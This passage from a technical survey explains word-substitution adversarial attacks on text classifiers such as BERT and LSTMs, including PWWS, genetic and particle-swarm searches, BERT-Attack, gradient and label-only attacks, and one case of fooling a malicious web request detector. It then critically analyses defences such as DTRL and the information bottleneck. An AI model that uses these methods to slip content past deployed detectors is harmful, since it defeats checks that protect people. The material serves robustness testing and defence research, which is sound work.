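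The saliency S(wᵢ) is the drop in the true label's probability when a marker for an unknown word takes the place of wᵢ. PWWS also tries every WordNet synonym of wᵢ in the original text and selects the one that lowers the true label's probability the most. This drop is ΔPᵢ. The score that determines the order is

H(wᵢ) = softmax(S)ᵢ · ΔPᵢ,

where softmax(S)ᵢ is the weight that the softmax function gives to the word's saliency. PWWS then makes the selected substitutions in descending order of H until the answer changes.

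The softmax weakens the influence of saliency. Suppose one word has a saliency of 0.30 and its best synonym lowers the probability by 0.10, while another has a saliency of 0.05 and its best synonym lowers the probability by 0.15. The first word's weight is only e^(0.30 − 0.05) = 1.28 times as large, so its weighted drop is still smaller (1.28 × 0.10 = 0.128, compared with 0.15) and PWWS replaces the second word first.

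Ren and colleagues compared PWWS with a version that used the same synonyms but went through the text from left to right. Against a convolutional network on IMDB, the left-to-right version reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 10.0% and changed 15.1% of the words. PWWS reduced it to 5.5% and changed 3.8%, so its ordering mainly reduced the number of words changed. Choosing synonyms at random left accuracy at 45.4%, so the choice of synonym affected accuracy more than the order did.

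PWWS can also replace names. For example, it can swap a place name for another that is frequent but does not occur in texts of the true class. Ren and colleagues consider this a slight change in meaning, but it can make an accurate news item false. TextAttack's version uses only WordNet synonyms.

PWWS uses many queries because it tests every candidate before making any changes. For a text with 20 replaceable words and 10 candidates for each, where three substitutions are enough, PWWS needs about 220 queries. TextFooler needs about 50 because it tests candidates only for the words it reaches. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) compares PWWS with a plain greedy search, which tests every possible single substitution at each step and keeps the best. PWWS used more queries than greedy search in 8 of 15 experiments, and its success rate was 2.5 points lower on average. It succeeded more often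 than methods that rank words by deleting or blanking out each one, but those methods use fewer queries.

### Genetic and particle-swarm searches

Greedy attacks develop one text at a time. A population search develops many, so it can combine substitutions from different attempts.

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used a genetic algorithm. Its basic operation picks a word at random, with a preference for words that have many neighbours, and finds up to 8 candidates among counter-fitted vectors. A language model then keeps the 4 that fit the context best, and the attack inserts the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label. The search has three stages:

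1. It applies this operation to the original text 60 times to create the first generation.
2. It asks the victim model for the probability of the wrong label for each text, and stops if one of them already fools the model.
3. Otherwise it keeps the best text and creates 59 new ones. For each, it selects two parents, with a higher chance for texts that came closer to fooling the model, takes each word at random from one parent or the other, and applies the basic operation once more.

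The second and third stages repeat up to 20 times. A full run can take about 6,000 queries, because each new text needs up to four queries to choose a word and one to evaluate the result.

Alzantot and colleagues attacked an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, on IMDB reviews cut to 100 words. The genetic search succeeded on 97% of the reviews and changed 14.7% of the words. A greedy version, which applied the basic operation to a single text instead of a population, succeeded on 52%. It was a weak baseline because it picked the words to replace at random, so the gap doesn't show that the population is essential. *Searching for a Search Method* compares the genetic algorithm with beam search, which keeps the eight best texts at each step. The genetic algorithm used more queries in 11 of 15 experiments and had a higher success rate in only one.

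The language model also weakens the genetic attack by filtering out candidate substitutions. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) reports that it removed an average of 65% of them. A later variant, the improved genetic algorithm (IGA), can change the same word more than once.

Zang and colleagues replaced the genetic algorithm with particle-swarm optimisation (PSO), a method modelled on flocks of birds. Each particle is a complete altered text, and the attack remembers the best text each particle has reached and the best text of the whole swarm. In every round a particle may copy words from either of them. A number v for each word position, called its velocity, controls how likely the copying is. It changes according to

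v ← ω·v + (1 − ω)·[I(p, x) + I(g, x)],

where x is the particle's current word, p is the word at that position in its own best text, and g is the word there in the swarm's best text. I is 1 if the two words are the same and −1 if they differ. The weight ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the search. If the particle moves towards one of the best texts, it copies the word with probability 1/(1 + e^(−v)). For example, with v = 0 and ω = 0.8, a word that differs from both best texts gets a velocity of 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4, and the chance of copying is 40%.

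Particles mostly move towards their own best texts at first and towards the swarm's best text later. Random substitutions keep the search from settling too early, but they become less likely as more words differ from the original. The chance is 80% when 10% of the words differ and zero when 50% do.

Particle swarm optimisation (PSO) takes its candidate substitutes from HowNet, which covers many words that have no synonyms in WordNet. Zang and colleagues ran PSO with 60 particles for 20 rounds and fooled a bidirectional LSTM on all the IMDB reviews they attacked.

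### BERT-Attack and BAE

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) and *BAE* (2020) still rank words and then replace them, but they get the candidate replacements from a masked language model. BERT-ATTACK leaves the original word in the text while BERT predicts alternatives, whereas BAE masks it.

BAE can also insert new words, as *Breaking BERT* (2025) notes. To stay within the word-substitution threat model, a tester should use BAE-R, the variant that only replaces words.

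When BERT splits a word into fragments, BERT-Attack finds alternatives for each fragment and then combines them, which can produce a very large number of candidates. With 48 alternatives per fragment, a word of four fragments has 48⁴, or about 5.3 million, possible replacements (Tuck and Verma, 2026, *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*). In the film review above, BERT splits "monotonous" into "mono", "ton" and "ous", which gives 48³, or 110,592. Tuck and Verma therefore used a version from another toolkit that swaps only whole words, so two papers that report results for "BERT-Attack" may have run different attacks.

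### Attacks that use gradients

An attacker with access to the model's parameters does not need the deletion queries. One backward pass, the calculation normally used in training, gives the gradient for every word vector at once. The gradient indicates how a small change in that vector would affect the loss, a number that is low when the model confidently gives the right answer. A word with a large gradient is a promising candidate for substitution.

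A2T ranks words in this way. Like TextFooler, it takes its replacements from counter-fitted vectors, according to *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026). A variant, A2T-MLM, gets them from a masked language model instead. Both still query the victim model to test candidate replacements.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, use the gradient to choose the replacement too. Their attack, FGPM, estimates the effect of replacing a word with vector w by a candidate with vector c as

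(c − w) · ∇J,

where ∇J is the gradient of the loss for that word. Suppose the vectors have only two dimensions and the gradient is (0.4, −0.2). A candidate that differs from the original word by (0.3, 0.1) scores 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10, and one that differs by (0.1, −0.1) scores 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06. FGPM prefers the first candidate. The estimate assumes that the loss changes roughly in a straight line between the two words, which becomes less reliable the further apart they are.

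Wang, Yang and colleagues attacked a convolutional network on 200 AG News items. FGPM took 8 seconds, PWWS 122 and IGA 965. FGPM and PWWS both reduced accuracy from 87.5% to 37.5%, and IGA reduced it to 30.0%. Against an LSTM, FGPM took 29 seconds and PWWS took 28,203. This gap is so much larger that it probably reflects the software as well as the method. Query counts are therefore a better way to compare attacks that do not use gradients.

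People who test their own classifier have its parameters, so they can use gradient-based attacks even if no outsider could.

### Attacks that see only labels

TextFooler's ranking is of little use without probabilities, so many label-only attacks start by replacing words until the label is wrong, often changing far more than necessary. They then restore the original words one by one, keeping each restoration that leaves the label wrong. This can be slow because the attacker learns from each query only whether the current text is still misclassified.

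*LBA* (2026) uses a fixed query budget to search for the highest-quality altered text that changes the label, where quality increases with fluency and similarity to the original. It samples candidate texts using prior knowledge and the results of earlier queries. The success rate of a label-only attack is hard to interpret unless its query budget is also reported.

### Saving queries

Attacks that use the classifier's output probabilities now need fewer queries too. An attack that ranks words by deletion needs one query per word before it makes its first change, or 215 for an average IMDB review. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) combines this ranking with a search that removes larger pieces of text and narrows down the influential ones. If only one word mattered, repeatedly halving the text would find it in about 8 rounds of two queries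 each, or about 16 queries instead of 215. Real classifiers usually rely on several words, which is why it helps to combine the two methods. The reduction should be greatest for long texts.

The same attack tests WordNet synonyms in order of similarity and stops as soon as one changes the classifier's prediction. TextFooler tests all the candidates for a word before it chooses. Stopping early saves queries but may miss a better substitute further down the list.

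### How the attacks compare

The query counts in the table come from different experiments and are only a rough guide. The TextFooler counts are for attacks on BERT. The genetic search count comes from Morris and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues measured the BERT-Attack counts. The figure for PSO assumes one query per particle in each round.

| Attack | Access needed | Source of candidates | Search method | Typical number of queries |
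|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Probabilities | Counter-fitted vectors | Deletion ranking, then greedy | 166 (MR), 357 (AG News), 1,134 (IMDB) |
| PWWS | Probabilities | WordNet, names | Saliency × probability change, then greedy | One per word and one per candidate |
| Genetic | Probabilities | Counter-fitted vectors, language-model filter | Population with recombination | About 3,200 (MR) |
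| PSO | Probabilities | HowNet | Particle swarm | Up to about 1,260 |
| BERT-Attack | Probabilities | Masked language model, word visible | Importance ranking, then greedy | 139 (tweets), 4,336 (spam emails) |
| BAE-R | Probabilities | Masked language model, word hidden | Importance ranking, then greedy | One per word, then one per tested candidate |
| A2T | Gradients | Counter-fitted vectors or masked language model | Gradient ranking, then greedy | One backward pass, then one query per tested candidate |
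| FGPM | Gradients | Counter-fitted vectors | Gradient projection | One backward pass per substitution |
| LBA | Label only | Synonyms | Sampling | Fixed in advance |

The original papers reported high success rates against undefended models, mostly on IMDB:

| Attack and year | Victim model | Test set | Attack success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic, 2018 | LSTM | IMDB (100 words) | 97.0% | 14.7% |
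| Genetic, 2018 | Simple feed-forward network | SNLI | 70.0% | 23.0% |
| PWWS, 2019 | Convolutional network | IMDB | 93.6% | 3.8% |
| PWWS, 2019 | Convolutional network | AG News | 37.4% | 16.8% |
| TextFooler, 2019 | LSTM | IMDB | 99.7% | 5.1% |
| TextFooler, 2019 | BERT | IMDB | 85.0% | 6.1% |
| TextFooler, 2019 | BERT | SNLI | 95.5% | 18.5% |
| PSO, 2019 | Bidirectional LSTM | IMDB | 100% | – |

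These figures mainly have historical value, since the victim models and constraints differ. Zhao and Mao provide a fairer comparison because they ran several attacks against the same undefended BERT models with TextAttack's default settings. The success rates below are calculated from the accuracies they reported.

| Attack | MR | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 94.9% | 95.2% | 98.1% |
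| IGA | 90.1% | 86.9% | 99.1% |
| PSO | 93.3% | 91.5% | 92.9% |
| PWWS | 89.2% | 86.7% | 98.5% |

TextFooler comes first on two of the three datasets even though its search is among the simplest. Zang and colleagues had left TextFooler out of their comparison because PWWS did better in almost all their experiments. The two papers used different victim models and settings, so neither ranking establishes which attacks work best in general.

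As in the tests by Morris and colleagues, the candidate set can matter more than the search. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, gave PWWS synonyms from counter-fitted vectors instead of WordNet. BERT's accuracy then fell from 94.6% to 68.0% on AG News and from 92.3% to 40.7% on IMDB, and the genetic attack did no better. TextFooler's results on the same datasets show that BERT is more vulnerable to synonym attacks than these results alone would suggest.

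The ranking of attacks also varies with the type of text. *WADBERT* (2026) tests a BERT-based detector of malicious web requests. On both of the paper's datasets, A2T-MLM had the highest success rate and TextFooler the lowest. The detector's accuracy under the attacks ranged from 63.2% to 83.9%. The paper notes that a high similarity score does not guarantee that an altered request is still valid or harmful. A web server might reject some of the texts that fooled the detector.

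### Testing a classifier with TextAttack

Most of these attacks are available in TextAttack, which builds each one from four parts:

- a goal, such as any wrong answer;
- a transformation, which proposes substitutions;
- constraints, which reject some of them;
- a search method, which decides what to try next.

The toolkit's recipe for the genetic attack, for example, specifies 60 texts per generation, up to 20 rounds, 8 candidates per word and changes to at most 20% of the words. It forbids changing function words or changing the same word twice. For sentence pairs, it allows changes only to the second sentence. Because the parts are separate, a tester can swap the search method while keeping the candidates and constraints the same, to see whether the search method caused a difference in success rates.

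The toolkit's implementations do not always match the original papers. Its version of PWWS, for example, omits the name replacements. A test report should therefore give the toolkit version and all settings as well as the name of the attack. *Lost In Translation* (2023), for instance, lists a minimum sentence similarity of 0.84 and the method of ranking words.

Researchers often attack 1,000 test texts, but Wang, Yang and colleagues used only 200 because some of the attacks were slow. If the true accuracy under attack is 50%, a random sample of 200 texts gives a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points. With 1,000 texts, it is about 3 points. A small sample can show that an undefended model's accuracy collapses, but it cannot reliably separate two defences that are a few points apart.

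It makes sense to begin with TextFooler and BAE, which *destroR* (2025) describes as standard baselines, and then add an attack that gets its candidate words from a different source. Tuck and Verma still used TextAttack in 2026 to run TextFooler and the character-level attack DeepWordBug. They write that recent attacks often succeed more than 90% of the time against leading models similar to BERT. A single run may give a misleading result if the classifier's answers vary between identical queries, as they do with Wang and Wang's defence, which inserts random synonyms (*Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, 2020).

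## Training with adversarial examples as labels for the non-robust part

Disentangled Text Representation Learning (DTRL), a defence that Zhao and Mao introduced in 2022, learns from adversarial examples that the defender generates by running two attacks on the training set. One part of the representation learns the task label, and the other learns whether a text is natural or adversarial. A discriminator, a small network that distinguishes matched pairs of vectors from shuffled pairs, pushes the two parts towards independence. Zhao and Mao published a journal version with Daniel Zeng in 2024, and its abstract gives the same objective and conclusion.

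### Two encoders on top of BERT

DTRL starts from the vector of 768 numbers that BERT computes for its classification marker. Two small networks, called encoders, each pass this vector through three layers, which output 768, 384 and finally 32 numbers (24 for SST-2). The robust encoder produces a vector Zᵣ, from which a single output layer computes the probabilities of the task labels. The non-robust encoder produces a vector Zₙ, from which another output layer predicts whether the input is natural or adversarial, which Zhao and Mao call the domain label. The discriminator takes Zᵣ and Zₙ side by side and returns one number.

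Each encoder has about 0.9 million weights, less than 1% of BERT's 110 million. After training, the classifier needs only BERT, the robust encoder and its output layer, so it runs at almost the same speed as plain BERT. Training also updates BERT, so the domain label and the discriminator influence the vector that both encoders receive. Some of DTRL's robustness may come from these changes to BERT rather than from the split into robust and non-robust parts.

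### Signs of an attack and features that an attack exploits

Zᵣ and Zₙ are hard to keep independent if both predict the task label. Training Zₙ to predict the domain label avoids this problem, since the attacks alter texts of every class and whether a text is adversarial therefore has little to do with whether it is positive or negative. Zᵣ can predict the task label well, and Zₙ the domain label, while the two remain nearly independent.

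The drawback is that Zₙ no longer has to contain non-robust features as Ilyas and colleagues define them. Zhao and Mao justify the domain label by noting that adversarial texts differ from natural ones in fluency and in how common their words are. These differences are signs of an attack, but not necessarily the features it exploited.

In the earlier toy example, 60% of positive reviews contain "film" and 60% of negative ones contain "flick". Suppose an attacker changes every positive review to "flick" and every negative one to "film". Half of all reviews contain "film" both before and after the attack, so the word alone doesn't help predict the domain label, even though it is completely non-robust. To detect the attack, the non-robust encoder would have to use the mismatch between the word and the sentiment of the rest of the review. If it learns to do this, the discriminator will discourage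 Zᵣ from storing both the word and the sentiment, as intended. If it relies on easier signs, such as rare words or bad grammar, the word can stay in Zᵣ.

The altered texts used in training contain many signs of alteration that are easier to detect than non-robust features. In Zhao and Mao's experiments, TextFooler changed an average of 32% of the words in the SST-2 texts it altered. Making Zᵣ ignore rare or awkward words may well help against attacks that insert them, but this is narrower than removing non-robust features.

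### Deriving the objective

Zhao and Mao adapted their derivation from Cheng, Min and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Disentangled Text Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, who wanted to separate the style of a sentence from its content. It begins with the variation of information, a distance between two variables:

VI(U;V) = H(U) + H(V) − 2·I(U;V).

Here I is mutual information and H is entropy, the average amount of information needed to state a variable's value (1 bit for a fair coin). The distance adds up what each variable contains and the other lacks. It is zero if each determines the other, and it obeys the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third variable is never shorter than the direct route. For a text X and its two vectors, this means

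VI(X;Zᵣ) + VI(X;Zₙ) ≥ VI(Zᵣ;Zₙ).

Zhao and Mao treat the gap between the two sides as a measure of disentanglement, with a smaller gap being better. Inserting the definition makes the entropies of Zᵣ and Zₙ cancel, and leaves

gap = 2·H(X) + 2·[I(Zᵣ;Zₙ) − I(X;Zᵣ) − I(X;Zₙ)].

The entropy of the texts is fixed by the dataset, so only the part in square brackets matters for training. That part treats Zᵣ and Zₙ identically, so Zhao and Mao use the task label Y and the domain label Y′ to tell them apart. An encoder that sees only the text cannot know more about a label than the text reveals, and it follows that I(X;Zᵣ) ≥ I(Zᵣ;Y) and I(X;Zₙ) ≥ I(Zₙ;Y′). Replacing the larger quantities by the smaller ones gives the final objective, which DTRL tries to make as low as possible:

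I(Zᵣ;Zₙ) − I(Zᵣ;Y) − I(Zₙ;Y′).

This is an upper bound on the part in square brackets. Zhao and Mao justify the inequalities with the chain X → Zᵣ → Y, but the inequalities do not follow from it. Cheng and colleagues give the correct order, with the text between the vector and the label.

To see what each quantity rewards, suppose a text X consists of two independent bits, A for its sentiment and B for whether an attack has altered it. Then H(X) = 2, Y = A and Y′ = B.

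| Zᵣ contains | Zₙ contains | Gap | Final objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0 | −2 |
| A | A | 2 | 0 |
| A and B | A and B | 0 | 0 |

The last row contradicts a claim behind the derivation. Cheng and colleagues write that the gap is zero only if the information in the text splits completely into two independent parts, and Zhao and Mao make a similar statement. But the gap is also zero when both vectors are full copies of the text. In general, if each encoder works from the text alone, the gap equals twice the information about the text that is missing from the two vectors combined, so it measures completeness rather than separation.

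The separated version does score better under the final objective, because the labels limit what each vector can gain, while the objective still penalises any information the vectors share. So the objective is sensible, but its justification comes mostly from the two sets of labels and very little from the variation of information.

Zhao and Mao acknowledge that their approximations make the bound loose, and a rough calculation gives a sense of how loose. If each of the 9,595 training texts in MR receives its own vector Zᵣ, the vector identifies the text, and I(X;Zᵣ) over the training set is log₂ 9,595, or about 13 bits. A label with two values can contribute at most 1 bit to I(Zᵣ;Y). DTRL can therefore reach a very good value of its objective while discarding nearly everything else in the text, such as the plot of the film. This may be harmless or even useful for a classifier, but a low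 value of the objective is weak evidence about the quantity it is supposed to bound.

### From mutual information to trainable losses

Computing mutual information exactly requires the full probability distributions of the vectors, so DTRL replaces the three terms with quantities that neural networks can estimate.

For the two label terms, it uses a standard lower bound, which Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, trace to work by Barber and Agakov. Let q(y|zᵣ) be the probability that the output layer gives to the correct label y after reading the vector zᵣ. Then

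I(Zᵣ;Y) ≥ H(Y) + average of log q(y|zᵣ).

The average of −log q(y|zᵣ) is the cross-entropy, the loss that classifiers normally minimise. Ordinary training therefore raises a lower bound on the mutual information. With two equally common labels, H(Y) is 1 bit. If the classifier gave every correct label a probability of 0.8, the cross-entropy would be −log₂ 0.8 = 0.32 bits, and Zᵣ would carry at least 0.68 bits about the label. The bound becomes exact when the classifier's probabilities match the true ones. The same reasoning applies to Zₙ and the domain label. (Zhao and Mao print the probability of the vector given the label, instead of the label given the vector, but their training procedure uses the ordinary cross-entropy.)

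DTRL uses the discriminator to reduce the term I(Zᵣ;Zₙ). The method comes from earlier work on images, including *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018). A matched pair contains the Zᵣ and Zₙ of the same text. Shuffling the vectors within a batch produces pairs whose Zᵣ and Zₙ come from different texts and are approximately independent. If the discriminator cannot distinguish the two kinds of pair, the Zᵣ and Zₙ of one text are as unrelated as those of two different texts.

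In DTRL, the discriminator's output D is the probability that a pair is shuffled. For a perfect discriminator, (1 − D)/D equals the ratio inside the logarithm of the mutual information formula. A matched pair with D = 0.2 has a ratio of 4 and contributes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, while a pair with D = 0.5 contributes nothing. The encoders minimise −log D for matched pairs, which is one of the two terms in log((1 − D)/D) = log(1 − D) − log D. This pushes them towards lower mutual information, but the value of the loss is not an estimate of it.

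Real discriminators are imperfect, and a weak one fails to detect dependence that exists. Cheng and colleagues point out that lower-bound estimates are unsuitable for minimising mutual information, since the true value can be high even when the estimate is low. They derived an upper bound instead, which DTRL's discriminator does not provide. In their experiments on online reviews, removing the mutual information term raised the difference between the content vectors of positive and negative reviews from 0.063 to 0.217 on one measure. Such a term can thus remove unwanted information from a text representation, at least with their estimator.

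High mutual information is particularly hard to measure. Poole and colleagues found that the usual lower bounds become either biased or erratic, and one popular estimator can never exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 6 bits for a batch of 64. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that without assumptions about the data, no method can give a high-confidence lower bound above about 2·ln N + 5 for N samples. For 64 samples, that is 13.3 in natural units, or 19 bits. A discriminator can still detect that two vectors are related and help make them less dependent, but its failure to detect a relation does not prove that they are independent.

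Kim and Mnih call low dependence "necessary but not sufficient" for meaningful disentanglement, because a vector that contains no information about the input is independent of everything. DTRL's two label losses prevent this by training each vector to predict a label.

### One training step

Before the main stage, Zhao and Mao train the two classifiers and the discriminator for a few iterations so that their outputs are meaningful. Each step then proceeds as follows:

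1. Draw a batch of 64 texts with task labels. BERT and the robust encoder turn each into a vector Zᵣ, and the output layer's predictions give the task loss.
2. Draw 64 texts from the pool of natural and adversarial texts. Compute both vectors for each, and predict the domain label from Zₙ to get the domain loss.
3. Pass the 64 matched pairs from the second batch to the discriminator and average −log D.
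4. Add the three losses and update BERT, the encoders and the output layers, leaving the discriminator as it is.
5. Shuffle the vectors within the second batch to make mismatched pairs. Update the discriminator alone, so that it gives a higher D to these and a lower D to the matched pairs.

Suppose that, on average, the task classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the domain classifier gives the correct label 0.7, and the discriminator gives matched pairs a D of 0.2. In natural logarithms, the losses are then roughly 0.11, 0.36 and 1.61. The discriminator's term is the largest, so much of the update goes into making matched pairs look shuffled. If the encoders raise D to 0.5, that term falls to 0.69.

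In the paper's formula for the overall loss, the discriminator maximises a quantity it should minimise. The pseudocode has the correct sign, so it is the version to follow when implementing DTRL.

A more serious ambiguity concerns which texts the task classifier trains on. The main text defines the task data in the first step as original texts only. According to the appendix, however, DTRL without the domain classifier and the discriminator becomes adversarial data augmentation, in which the task classifier also trains on altered texts with their original labels. These two descriptions cannot both be true of the same program. If the task classifier does train on altered texts, it can learn to classify them correctly directly from those examples, without the split.

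### The cost of the adversarial texts

Zhao and Mao ran TextFooler and DeepWordBug, which misspells words, on the training sets. Their targets were ordinary fine-tuned BERT models.

| Test set | Training texts | TextFooler texts | DeepWordBug texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | about 9,600 | 9,065 | 7,878 |
| SST-2 | about 67,000 | 59,072 | 51,501 |
| SNLI | about 550,000 (half attacked) | 257,282 | 248,246 |

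They attacked only half of the SNLI training set because of the time it took. Jin and colleagues needed an average of 60 queries per SNLI pair, so running TextFooler on 275,000 pairs takes around 16 million queries. Attacking MR takes about 1.6 million queries, at 166 per sentence.

Zhao and Mao tested DTRL only on short texts, and longer texts would take far more time to attack. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) measured 17,268 seconds for TextFooler to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews. At that speed, attacking the 25,000 reviews in the IMDB training set would take five days. Their own attack, A2T, needed 5,988 seconds for 1,000 reviews. Ranking words by gradient instead of deletion cut TextFooler's time by about half, and using a smaller model to compare sentences reduced it further.

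Yoo and Qi attacked only 20% of the training set before each pass through the data, and found that fewer adversarial texts often gave better results than more. DTRL might not need all of its adversarial texts either. Zhao and Mao list 400 training steps for the best SST-2 model. With 64 texts per batch, the domain classifier would see at most 25,600 texts, fewer than a quarter of the 110,573 adversarial texts they generated. But they also state that all methods trained for ten passes through the SST-2 data, which would take over 10,000 steps, so the 400 steps may cover only one stage.

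Yoo and Qi repeat the attack during training, so their adversarial texts exploit the model's current weaknesses. DTRL's texts stay the same throughout and exploit the weaknesses of a different, undefended model. The non-robust encoder therefore learns what successful attacks on plain BERT look like, but attacks on DTRL itself may tend to use other substitutions.

### Results against the attacks that supplied the training texts

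In the 2022 version, Zhao and Mao attacked 1,000 test texts each from MR and SNLI and all 872 from SST-2. They compared DTRL with undefended BERT, adversarial data augmentation and five other methods. The success rates in the last column can be calculated from the accuracies.

| Test set | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under DeepWordBug | Accuracy under TextFooler | TextFooler success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
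| MR | BERT | 86.5% | 15.3% | 4.4% | 94.9% |
| | Augmentation | 82.8% | 16.6% | 7.1% | 91.4% |
| | DTRL | 87.0% | 35.0% | 19.3% | 77.8% |
| SST-2 | BERT | 92.4% | 17.7% | 4.4% | 95.2% |
| | Augmentation | 93.5% | 24.4% | 8.3% | 91.1% |
| | DTRL | 92.2% | 40.8% | 17.8% | 80.7% |
| SNLI | BERT | 89.1% | 6.6% | 1.7% | 98.1% |
| | Augmentation | 89.6% | 17.0% | 5.1% | 94.3% |
| | DTRL | 89.7% | 24.1% | 14.6% | 83.7% |

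DTRL's accuracy under TextFooler is at least four times BERT's on every dataset, while clean accuracy changes by less than one percentage point. Most attacks still succeed. Of 1,000 MR sentences, DTRL classifies 870 correctly before the attack, and TextFooler makes it misclassify 677 of those. The improvement is larger against DeepWordBug, but that attack is outside the word-substitution threat model.

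None of the other methods exceeded 9.9% under TextFooler on any of the three datasets. The comparison with augmentation is the most informative because DTRL also uses adversarial texts. Morris and colleagues had earlier added 7,382 TextFooler texts to the MR training set and found the resulting model about as easy to attack as before. Jin and colleagues, however, reported some gain from augmentation in a preliminary experiment on MR and SNLI. DTRL's advantage probably doesn't come simply from having adversarial texts. It could come from the narrow vectors or the domain classifier as much as from encouraging independence.

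Another comparison method, *Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2020), also splits the representation and uses a discriminator, but its second part helps to reconstruct the input. It scored between 7.3% and 8.7% under TextFooler. Zhao and Mao infer from this that adversarial texts contain more non-robust features than original ones. The inference is weak because this baseline was trained without adversarial texts. Zhao and Mao had also replaced its image decoder with a text decoder, whose loss they found hard to balance against the others.

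The two attacks in the table also produced DTRL's training texts. Yoo and Qi consider it "hardly surprising" when a model resists the attack it trained on, and recommend testing with others. Zhao and Mao also ran four other attacks, and the gains were mostly smaller.

### Model selection, batch size and vector length

According to the appendix, Zhao and Mao stopped training early and selected the model with the best accuracy on the test set. Researchers normally choose settings on separate validation data and use the test set once, at the end, because otherwise some of the reported accuracy reflects lucky choices. The paper does not specify whether "accuracy" here means clean accuracy or accuracy under attack. Selecting on accuracy under attack would directly inflate the main results.

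This practice is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Zhao and Mao considered four batch sizes and three learning rates, or twelve combinations. If twelve models each had about a 19% chance of classifying each of 1,000 test texts correctly under attack, the best would beat the average by about 2 percentage points by chance alone. DTRL improves on BERT by 13 to 15 points. However, real training runs can differ by more than this, and Zhao and Mao report the best result for each method, not an average over several runs. They also adjusted the length of the vectors and the number of training steps. A replication should hold back part of the training set for choosing these settings and repeat the training with different random seeds.

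DTRL's robustness depends on the batch size. On MR under DeepWordBug, small batches gave low and unstable accuracy, and large batches gave consistently better results. Zhao and Mao attribute this to the shuffling, because a small batch has few mismatched pairs from which to estimate mutual information. Kim and Mnih also needed large enough batches for stable training, and found that 64 worked well for representations of 10 numbers. DTRL also uses a batch size of 64, for pairs with 64 numbers in total, or 48 on SST-2. Batch size affects ordinary training too, but Zhao and Mao did not report how changing it affects an undefended BERT or plain augmentation.

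Longer vectors raised clean accuracy, but beyond a certain length they reduced accuracy under attack. Zhao and Mao had expected something like this, because mutual information is harder to estimate for long vectors. A simpler possible explanation is that a layer of 32 numbers forces the classifier to discard most of BERT's 768, with or without a discriminator, and some of the discarded information may be what attackers exploit. Training a single encoder of the same width, with no second part and no discriminator, would help distinguish the two explanations.

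## Training with an information bottleneck and a second encoder

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, defended BERT with an information bottleneck, a single narrow layer trained to keep what predicts the label and pass on as little else of the input as possible. The defence used no adversarial texts. Xu and colleagues later added a second encoder and a discriminator, and named the result the Disentangled Information Bottleneck (DisIB). When they attacked the plain bottleneck under the same conditions, it gave most of the protection that DisIB did.

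### The bottleneck objective

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed the information bottleneck in 2000. For a text X, its label Y and the layer's output T, training minimises

−I(Y;T) + β·I(X;T).

The first term falls as T contains more information about the label. The second rises as T contains more information about the text, and the developer sets its weight, β. Setting β to 0 removes the second term, but if β is very high, the loss is lowest when T contains no information.

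In the earlier toy example, the choice between "film" and "flick" matches the sentiment 60% of the time. Storing which word a review uses takes 1 bit and gives only 0.03 bits of information about the label. At β = 0.1, the penalty for storing it is 0.1, which is more than the 0.03 gained, so the bottleneck drops this non-robust feature. A word choice that matches the sentiment 90% of the time gives 0.53 bits, so the bottleneck keeps it, even if an attacker can swap the words just as easily.

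The bottleneck therefore removes weak predictors and keeps strong ones, whether or not they are robust. It can still help if attacks on BERT mostly exploit weak predictors.

### A bound that a network can minimise

The cost I(X;T) equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between p(t|x), the distribution of the layer's output for one text, and p(t), its distribution over all texts. This divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another, and is zero if they are the same. Computing p(t) would require adding up the distributions for every possible text, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with a normal distribution q(t). The result can only be too high:

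I(X;T) ≤ average of KL[ p(t|x) ‖ q(t) ].

The gap between the two sides is the divergence between p(t) and q(t), which is never negative. The label term uses the ordinary cross-entropy, as in DTRL. The complete loss is the cross-entropy plus β times the average divergence.

The layer has to give each text a distribution instead of a fixed vector. Suppose that T is a single number, q(t) has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a text's distribution has mean m and standard deviation s. The divergence is then

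½ · (m² + s² − 1 − ln s²).

The penalty is zero when the mean m is 0 and the standard deviation s is 1, but the output then reveals nothing about the text. Moving m to 2 raises the penalty to 2.0 nats, and also reducing s to 0.1 raises it to 3.8. The layer therefore learns to give a text a distinctive and precise position only if this improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty. Other texts get overlapping distributions, and a small change to one of these texts may make little difference to the classifier.

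### The layer after BERT

Zhang and colleagues put the layer between BERT's output and the classifier. It outputs 100 numbers for SST-2 and AG News and 200 for IMDB, with β = 0.1 throughout. They chose these settings on separate development data and averaged their results over three training runs. The attacks could change at most 15% of the words. The table includes FreeLB, a form of adversarial training that makes small, harmful changes to the word vectors during training.

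| Test set | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler | Accuracy under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT | 93.2% | 25.3% | 20.7% |
| | Bottleneck | 93.3% | 37.6% | 32.9% |
| | Bottleneck + FreeLB | 94.1% | 40.4% | 33.3% |
| AG News | BERT | 94.5% | 9.1% | 13.3% |
| | Bottleneck | 94.2% | 68.6% | 60.7% |
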